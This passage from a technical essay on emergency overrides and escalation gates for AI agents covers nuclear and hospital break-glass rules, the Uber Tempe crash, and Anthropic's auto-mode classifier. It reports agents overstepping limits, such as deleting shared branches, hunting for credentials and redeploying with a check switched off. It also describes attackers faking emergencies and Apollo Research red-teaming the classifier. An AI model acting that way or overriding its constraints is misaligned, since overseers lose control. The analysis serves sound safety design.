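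Who should decide at the plant was also in dispute. Commissioner Gilinsky wanted a senior operator because, as he understood it, ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the basis and importance of the technical specifications. Paragraph (y) follows that view. But *When Licensees Depart from a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft NRC clarification, gives the decision to more senior plant staff if they are available, and they need neither an operator's licence nor a senior operator's agreement. This fits poorly with Gilinsky's reason, since these staff may know less about why a limit exists than the operator they outrank.

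In cases that are not emergencies, the plant must ask for a licence amendment if there is time. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains that the NRC can agree not to enforce a limit if an unexpected, temporary breach would force a shutdown with no benefit to safety. This discretion is much closer to ordinary escalation, because the rule owner decides the case. These routes make it easier to keep the emergency override narrow.

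The NRC expected plants to use the override rarely and promised to review each use carefully. It recognised that it might later disagree with some decisions, but said it would take enforcement action only if the plant had acted unreasonably in the circumstances. The override would not work without this assurance, because an operator who expected punishment for any decision that looked wrong in hindsight would tend to follow the constraint even when doing so was dangerous.

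### Break-glass access and optimistic security

Hospitals restrict who can open a patient's record, but in an emergency the patient may be unconscious and unable to consent, and the doctor may have no previous connection to the case. *Break-glass* access, named after the glass cover on a fire alarm, lets a clinician open the record anyway. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual conditions: the clinician must give a justification, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it later. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) report in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* that hospitals in Norway, where the term is self-authorization, must check such access for abuse and treat clear misuse as a data breach.

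Dean Povey's 1999 paper *Optimistic Security* generalizes the idea. Access rules often fail to match what people legitimately need to do, so Povey proposed letting users exceed their normal privileges and enforcing the policy afterwards, on the assumption that most users have good reasons. For this to be safe, the system has to record each action and who took it, and administrators have to be able to undo it. Povey also called for a constrained entry point, so that nobody exceeds their privileges by accident, and for deterrents such as disciplinary action.

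Break-glass access meets only some of Povey's conditions. A hospital can record who opened a file, but it can't make that person forget the contents, so it has to rely on deterrence. The retention change in the disk-space example has the same weakness, because the gate could log the edit and attribute it to a session, but nobody could undo the deletions. The change would meet the conditions if expired copies went to a holding area before deletion. A designer can therefore sometimes make an override safer by first building a way to undo it.

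Designers can also limit the access an override gives. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a design for health records in which one component assesses the evidence of an emergency but can't grant access. Its assessment leads to a signed token that specifies which information the clinician may see and for how long, and a separate controller enforces those limits. A program can then check the scope and duration parts of "to the extent required", but deciding whether the emergency is real still takes judgement.

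### When the exception becomes routine

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) provides the best-known evidence on how people use such overrides. It examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient record system, which had an exception route around its normal rules. Staff used this route so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that the researchers no longer considered it an exception.

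Frequent use also undermines the review that is supposed to justify the override. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that nobody could feasibly audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the stated reasons were uninformative or chosen from a fixed list. If staff override the rules 1,000 times a day and a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing every case would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working full time. Auditors can't easily narrow the search either, because if honest staff use the exception routinely, using it is almost no evidence of snooping.

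Where staff had given informative reasons, the logs still showed which needs the normal rules failed to meet, and the researchers used those reasons as starting points for new requirements. Rules that met these needs would leave fewer exceptions to audit. A later thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concluded that access should follow the process of care, which changes quickly and is often unpredictable.

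Norway's Auditor General, Riksrevisjonen, found more basic failures at four hospital trusts. None of them systematically followed up on staff access to patient records, and in two, employees had borrowed each other's user names and passwords. When people share accounts, a log can't reliably show who took an action. Software agents can create the same problem when they run under a user's credentials, because the log may show only the user's name.

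Automation can take over some of the review. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* describes a monitoring system at a large academic medical centre that flagged 444 employees for opening records without permission in the first seven months of 2018. About half of them received an email warning the same night. In tests by Yeng and colleagues, the highest precision (the share of flagged cases that were correct) was 65.5% with one approach and 99.8% with another, but these tests used simulated logs, in which the researchers already know what counts as misuse.

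An override for agents would probably become routine even faster. AuthorizationBench included cases in which the permitted route took more steps than a forbidden one, and a single-call override is a very short route. The stated reason would also be weaker evidence. A busy doctor may pick the first option from a menu, but a language model can easily produce a detailed and plausible justification for almost any action. A reviewer would need evidence from outside the agent, such as the disk's actual free space.

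### Whether a system should decide for itself

Three different arrangements can all look like an emergency override by a machine or its user:

| Arrangement | Who judges that there is an emergency | Who chose the response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person overrides the system | the person | the same person | a doctor opens a restricted record |
| The system uses a fallback approved in advance | the system | the rule owner, beforehand | a driverless truck leaves the freeway when nobody answers it |
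| The system overrides its own rule | the system | the system | an agent deletes protected backups to keep a database running |

A fallback approved in advance is part of the rules, so a system that uses one stays within its authority. The fallback can still go badly wrong if the system misreads the situation, as in the Cruise collision or when the 737 MAX's software acted on faulty sensor data. But the rule owner can test the response beforehand and limit the harm it can do. Only the last arrangement gives the system the kind of authority a pilot has.

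US regulators have so far left the authority to break rules in an emergency with people, even where machines do much of the work. Under eCFR's *In-flight emergency*, a drone's remote pilot may break flight rules in an emergency and must report on request, as an airline pilot must. The newer reactor regulations in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* repeat the nuclear override almost word for word and still require a licensed person to approve any departure from the licence first. Under the same regulations, an automated control system may on its own refuse a demand for more or less power when meeting it could threaten safe operation, but it may not decide to depart from the licence.

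#### The case for giving systems this authority

The most obvious argument for letting a system break a constraint without asking first is that there may be no time to ask. A car may have less than a second to cross a solid line and avoid a child, and no remote assistant can answer in that time. A spacecraft near Mars is too far away for a quick reply. Sometimes the system can't reach anyone at all. For example, a network failure can cut off a server's agent from its operators just when the server has a problem.

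If a system has no authority to break a constraint, some emergencies will end in harm that it could have prevented. People are also not always better judges than the system. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the classifier caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did. If systems prove more reliable than the people on duty, requiring a person's approval could make emergencies worse.

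Most of these cases don't require a system to override its own rules, though. The rule owner can foresee that a car will sometimes need to cross a solid line, or that a system may lose contact, and can write the exceptions in advance. The argument for independent authority is strongest when the situation is urgent, nobody foresaw it, and every permitted action is dangerous. The central difficulty with the proposal is that these are also the cases with the least evidence that the system's judgement is good, since it has no record of similar cases.

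#### The case against

Agents are often far too confident in their own work, as Kaddour and colleagues found with programming tasks, and an emergency leaves little time to correct that overconfidence. One pilot's mistake affects one aircraft, but thousands of copies of a model that share a flaw could all respond to the same false emergency by breaking the same constraint on the same day.

Accountability is also weaker when a model breaks the constraint. The aviation and nuclear rules rely on a qualified person who has to explain the decision and can lose a licence over it. A model can produce a report, but it has no licence to lose, and its explanation may not reflect what caused its action. The company that deploys the model can take responsibility, but then people there have to decide in advance how much risk the model may take.

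The authority would also attract attackers. If an agent may break its constraints in an emergency, anybody who can make it believe in an emergency can get it to break them. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability that an apparent emergency is real, H the harm that breaking the constraint prevents if it is real, and B the harm that breaking it causes if it isn't. Breaking the constraint is better only when

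qH > (1 − q)B, or equivalently q > B/(B + H)

Suppose H is 20 times B, so the agent should act when q is above 1/21, or 4.8%. Real emergencies occur in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. The agent recognises 99% of them, but also wrongly detects an emergency in 0.1% of ordinary tasks, or about 10 in every 10,000. Then q is 0.99/(0.99 + 10), or 9%, and the authority to break the constraint is worth having even though the agent is wrong about ten times for every time it is right. If attackers learn of this authority and fake an emergency in another 10 tasks per 10,000, q falls to 0.99/20.99, or 4.7%, and the authority does more harm than good.

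These figures are invented, and an agent that could check an independent sensor would do better. But q depends partly on how attractive the override is to attackers, so a company can't determine q by testing the agent before anyone knows the override exists. Attackers can fool people with the same trick, but people can at least phone a colleague or look at the machine, which an agent often can't do.

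#### What AI developers tell their models

Developers' published rules for their models mostly discourage independent action. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to keep a strong preference for conventional, expected behaviour. If departing from what its users or operators want seems justified, Claude should choose the most cautious option available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, over drastic unilateral action. Anthropic's reasons resemble the objections above. Claude often has limited context, can't always verify claims or consult anyone, may be the target of deception meant to provoke a harmful intervention, and can repeat an error across many conversations.

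The constitution also contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to create biological weapons with the potential for mass casualties. Claude should not break these, however persuasive the argument. Anthropic notes that Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by refusing to act, but that refusal isn't automatically safe in other respects. A similar list for a car would need more care, because a moving car has no equivalent of refusing.

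OpenAI's Model Spec, as of late 2025, likewise prohibits its models from adopting goals of their own, such as enforcing law or morality, for instance through whistleblowing or vigilantism. For longer tasks, it requires the model to work within an agreed scope of autonomy. Both companies' rules are instructions and training targets, and the incidents in which agents broke explicit limits show that models can fail to follow them, so a gate still has to enforce any constraint that matters.

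#### An override for the disk-space agent

Suppose the company now has a constraint against reducing its stock of backups, and the disk will fill up in ten minutes and crash the customer database. The agent proposes deleting the oldest backups. The test in the nuclear rule would probably forbid this, because a compliant action is immediately apparent. The agent can pause a large reporting job that is writing to the disk.

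If there were no such job, the gate could call the administrator on duty with the evidence and the ten-minute deadline. The administrator could issue a token that lets the agent move the 20 oldest backups to another disk within the next hour, but not delete them. The rule owner would get a notice immediately, and the token would expire whether or not the agent had used it. The company must have given the administrator the power to issue such tokens beforehand, since normally only the rule owner has authority over backups.

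If nobody answered, the agent would use a fallback that the rule owner had already approved, such as making the database read-only. Customers couldn't place orders until somebody arrived, which might cost the company a night's sales. That is reasonable for a business that can recover lost sales but not lost backups. A hospital's database might need a different fallback, because staff who can't record a patient's medication could give the same dose twice.

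## Reviewing why the case arose

A cause review starts as soon as a case reaches the escalation tier, and it has seven steps:

1. Preserve the record of what the system knew, proposed and did.
2. Decide the pending action, or check what the fallback did in the meantime.
3. Identify the cause.
4. Decide how the gate should treat the whole class of such cases.
5. Change the rule, the detector, the agent or its surroundings.
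6. Test the change on logged cases.
7. Watch for the same cause to return.

The first two steps are urgent because logs expire and a system can stay in a safe state for only a limited time. The other steps can take days, as they often do for a spacecraft in safe mode.

For the first step, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose keeping records of the agent's actions, its decisions and escalations, its exchanges with people, and changes in its state. They have not tested the framework in a real deployment. For the disk-space agent, the company should also keep the version of the rules in force, the number of backups at the time and the exact text that the rule owner saw. Otherwise a reviewer may judge a past decision by current rules and facts.

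### Causes and remedies

The cause often makes little difference to how a pending action should be handled. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it misjudges what the action will affect, an attacker has planted instructions in something it read, or the model is pursuing a goal of its own. (Anthropic does not currently see the last in practice.) In all four cases, the defence is to block the action.

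The cause matters a great deal for preventing the next case, because each one needs a different remedy:

| Cause | What the record shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | no rule matched | write a rule for the whole class |
| Conflicting rules | two rules gave different answers and nobody had ranked them | rank them, or narrow one |
| Wrong rule | the rule applied as written, but following it does harm | amend or repeal it |
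| False alarm | the rules allowed the action and the detector misread it | adjust the detector or give it the missing fact |
| Agent overreach | the limit was clear and the agent tried to pass it | keep the limit, and restrict or retrain the agent |
| Changed environment | the rule was right until a fact behind it changed | update the rule, and monitor that fact |
| Hostile input | outside text steered the agent | block the source, and check other sessions that read it |

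A remedy for one cause can make another worse. Loosening a detector is reasonable after a false alarm, but after a hostile input it would help the attacker. False alarms and wrong rules are easy to confuse because both stop a harmless action. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to check whether the rule forbids the action. If it does, the rule is wrong, and adjusting the detector would only hide that.

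Overreach may need to be divided further. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, separates failures of task lineage (how one task led to another) from failures to identify a task's scope, and argues that they need different controls. Soto proposes that the surrounding system reauthorise the agent whenever its task changes materially. A reviewer could also use AuthorizationBench's 14 triggers as a checklist, because an agent that exceeded a limit under a vague instruction needs a different remedy from one that exceeded it to save a step.

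### One action and its class

Suppose the disk-space agent's request to run `backupctl set-retention 7` reaches the head of disaster recovery, who owns the backup rules. The change would delete 173 of the 180 nightly copies on the server's disk. A second site holds a tested duplicate of each copy, so no backup would be lost, and the head of disaster recovery approves the change.

Someone could easily add an "always allow" rule for `backupctl set-retention` at the same time. Suppose that a month later, an agent on another server has the same problem and runs the same command, but that server's copies have not reached the second site for 14 nights. The gate finds a matching rule and lets the command through, and the backup service deletes the only copies from seven of those nights. Nobody gets a notice, because the action is no longer unmapped.

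The approval was right, but the rule based on it was wrong. The first change was safe because of the duplicates, and the command doesn't show whether they exist. Basing a rule on a refusal would be no better. If the rule owner had refused a change on the second server and then banned all retention changes, the ban would also have blocked the harmless change on the first.

The rule owner therefore has to describe the class by its effect, and by the facts that decide whether the effect is acceptable. One possible rule covers any action that would remove backups, by whatever command or settings file:

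| Effect of the action | Gate's decision |
|---|---|
| every night still has a tested copy somewhere | ask the administrator on duty |
| some older nights lose their last copy, but the latest 30 keep one | ask the head of disaster recovery |
| any of the latest 30 nights loses its last copy | deny |
| the gate cannot establish which copies would remain | escalate |

The gate should get these facts from the backup services at both sites, not from the agent. The last row keeps the escalation tier available for cases that the new rule does not cover, such as a third kind of storage that the gate cannot query.

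Before the rule takes effect, the company can test it on past cases. Suppose the log holds 200 backup commands from the last quarter: 188 status checks, 9 new copies and 3 retention changes. A first draft that stops every command beginning with `backupctl` would have held all 200, while the rule above would have held only the 3 retention changes.

The test should also include altered cases, because a log contains only what agents have already tried. For example, switching off the nightly copy removes no backup, so the new rule would allow it. Testing such cases lets the rule owner fix the rule before an agent finds the gap. Replay also cannot show what an agent would have done after the first decision that the new rule would have changed.

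### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the car's software labelled her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
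|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary, and normally predicted that objects labelled as vehicles or bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane.

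The software never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could use a person's movement to predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk, but only while it kept detecting them as a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert told the operator that it had begun. When it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

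The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a personal phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The car reported no sensor or system failure, and every label led to an ordinary response, so a detector for faults or unmatched cases would not have triggered. The rapid relabelling was better evidence of trouble. Within the software's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. It was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and still about 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds before.

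Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times without exposing the problem. Operators could tag unusual behaviour on a tablet, but it showed the route and the car's movement, so they had little chance of noticing that the software kept relabelling an object.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes, which helps with any object that is hard to classify. The obvious new rule, to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere, might have changed nothing on its own, because the software had not recognised a pedestrian. Uber also let the software brake up to the permitted maximum to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision, and stopped switching off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving.

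Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber was testing its own repair on the crash that had prompted it. Volvo tested its braking system more broadly by simulating 20 variations in the woman's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was also assessing its own product, and it assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line, but varying the recorded case is a sensible way to check that a repair works beyond the original crash.

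### From an incident log to a tested repair

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved, including an attempt to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live database. It published five examples adapted from the log to illustrate what auto mode should block. The last column below matches each one to the closest group of default block rules:

| What the agent did | What made it doubtful | Group of rules |
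|---|---|---|
| told to "clean up old branches", it deleted branches on the shared server | the user may have meant only local ones | destroying or leaking data |
| after a login error, it searched for other credentials | they may have been for another task | crossing trust boundaries |
| told to cancel "my job", it tried to delete the one with the closest name | the job may have been somebody else's | bypassing review or affecting others |
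| it tried to share a script through an outside service | the script may have been confidential | destroying or leaking data |
| after a failed check, it retried a deployment with the check off | this could affect shared infrastructure | bypassing review or affecting others |

The rules are broader than the incidents. The rule closest to the cancelled-job incident covers any job or shared resource the agent did not create, whatever its name. The default list has more than twenty rules, including a fourth group on weakening security, for instance by switching off logging. It also exempts harmless actions that a rule would otherwise catch, such as installing software packages the project already lists.

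Anthropic does not say whether its test set of 52 overeager actions came from the same log. If the same incidents shaped both the rules and the test, the score would look better than it should. Uber's test on its own crash had this weakness.

The usual solution is to test a repair on cases its makers have never seen. Anthropic did this in a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, threats to safety and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks it had withheld.

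On the second set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets together, misses fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not give the starting rate for the second set alone. If it was also 12%, then 1,000 attacks would divide like this:

| | Caught after the repair | Missed after the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
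| Caught before | 862 | 18 | 880 |
| Missed before | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

The overall improvement of 42 is 60 repairs minus 18 new failures. A reviewer should examine each new failure, since one that destroys backups could outweigh many minor repairs.

This is good evidence that the change helped beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen. The test does not measure how often the classifier misses dangerous actions in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic also does not report whether the stronger classifier blocked more harmless actions. If Anthropic tunes the classifier on the results from the second set, it will need new attacks for the next test.

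### When the law requires a review

Nuclear regulation in the United States comes closest to requiring escalation for unforeseen cases. Under 10 CFR 50.72, a plant's operator must tell the NRC within eight hours if the plant is in an "unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety", even if nobody has been hurt. While the event continues, the operator must also immediately report any information about plant behaviour it does not understand.

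eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires a written report within 60 days that gives the cause of each failure or personnel error, if known, the corrective action planned, and any similar earlier events at the plant. Every emergency departure from the technical specifications under 10 CFR 50.54(x) needs such a report, so an override automatically leads to a review. The regulation exempts some minor breaches, such as a late equipment test that the equipment then passes.

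The NRC has narrowed these duties before. In 2000 it stopped requiring reports of conditions merely outside a plant's design basis, the set of conditions its safety systems must handle. The Federal Register's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) records that most commenters strongly objected to a proposed duty to report badly degraded components when the same problem could affect others.

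The eight-hour duty was still in force in July 2026. The newer reactor regulations, published on 30 March 2026 (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026), contain an equivalent duty. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry trade association, petitioned the NRC to stop requiring immediate reports of events that are not emergencies, and the NRC has also proposed changes to these notifications. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a wider revision of licensing and oversight that the NRC proposed in September 2026. The revision would apply to existing plants, so the duties may change again.

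Under the European Union's AI Act, harm triggers the review. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report and investigate serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must generally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure. Until they have informed the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

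The Act originally scheduled its high-risk rules for August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing most of them to as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Companies therefore have little experience with these reports. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have separately had to document and report serious incidents since August 2025.

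UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in use, report critical ones to the approval authority and have a process for dealing with safety gaps that appear after sale. In January 2026, the responsible UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which extends in-service reporting to other automated vehicles. The United States does not use the UN approval system, so neither regulation governs the robotaxis in San Francisco or Austin.

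None of these duties would normally apply to the retention change, particularly if the gate stopped it in time, so a company that wants to learn from such cases has to require the review in its own rules.

### How a review can mislead

A reviewer who knows the outcome tends to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. The braking distances for the Tempe crash can lead a reviewer to make this mistake. They show that the car had room to stop, but not that the relabelling was a clear warning at the time. If harmless objects also changed labels several times on most trips, a car that braked at each change would have been unusable. To judge the warning, a reviewer would need to know how often harmless objects changed labels, and the record of one crash cannot show that.

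A company can reduce hindsight bias by giving reviewers only the record up to the moment of decision and asking what they would have done. It should mix in similar cases that ended well, so that reviewers cannot assume every case ended badly.

People who expect punishment report less. The NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. A company can similarly keep its cause reviews separate from discipline, except in cases of deliberate abuse. But emergency authority depends on somebody answering for the decision, so the company still needs a separate way to hold people responsible. A similar pressure affects agents, because a company that chooses models mainly by how many tasks they finish will tend to favour those that raise fewer doubts.

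Reviews can also produce too many rules. If every incident adds one, the rules become harder to understand and more likely to conflict. Twenty rules have 190 pairs that might conflict, and forty have 780. Before adding a rule, the rule owner should check whether changing an existing one would cover the case, and whether the new rule would have helped in any other case.

Some cases aren't worth a full review. Let c be the cost of the review, ρ the chance that it leads to a change that works, n the number of future cases that such a change would prevent, and s the saving from each. The review pays for itself when

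ρns > c

Suppose a full review takes four hours and leads to a working change half the time. If each repeated case wastes ten minutes of somebody's time, the change has to prevent more than 48 cases for reviews to save time on average. If recreating lost files takes 1,000 minutes per case, preventing one is enough.

The company has to choose which cases to review individually because there are too many to review them all that way. At the classifier error rates in the earlier example, 10,000 actions would produce about 48 blocks, and reviewing each for four hours would take 192 hours. The company can instead log minor cases, group them by likely cause and review a group once it becomes large enough. A case that could have caused irreversible harm should get its own review even if it is the first of its kind.

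### Measuring whether reviews work

Three measures would show a company whether its cause reviews are doing any good. They are proposals, without a study behind them.

The recurrence rate is the share of completed reviews after which the same cause returns within a set period, such as 90 days. The period has to be long enough that an unrepaired cause would be likely to return within it. If retention requests used to come up in one of every 50 maintenance tasks, 60 tasks without one would be weak evidence of a repair, because that would happen about 30% of the time even if nothing had changed (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). The chance falls below 5% after 149 tasks without a request.

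The time to a rule change should be measured from the first case with a given cause, not from the start of the review. Otherwise, a company that ignores a problem for a year and then fixes it within a day of starting the review gets an excellent score. The median is better than the mean because one long dispute between departments could distort the mean.

The remaining measure is the share of escalations that changed nothing. If it is close to 100%, the gate may be escalating too many harmless cases, or the rule owner may be approving them without looking for a cause. A high share would also be an early sign that overrides have become as routine as they did in the hospital that Rostad and Edsberg studied. A very low share is not ideal either, because some reviews should conclude that the existing rule is right. The company should therefore record whether somebody confirmed the rule or simply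 closed the case.

A careless "always allow" rule would score well on all three measures. It takes seconds to add, it counts as a change, and retention requests never reach the escalation tier again. To detect the damage, the company also has to check a random sample of the actions that the gate allowed. If none of 200 sampled actions should have been escalated, the true share of allowed actions that should have been is probably below about 1.5%. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a month, that could still be as many as 150, so the company should sample more heavily from actions under recently changed rules.
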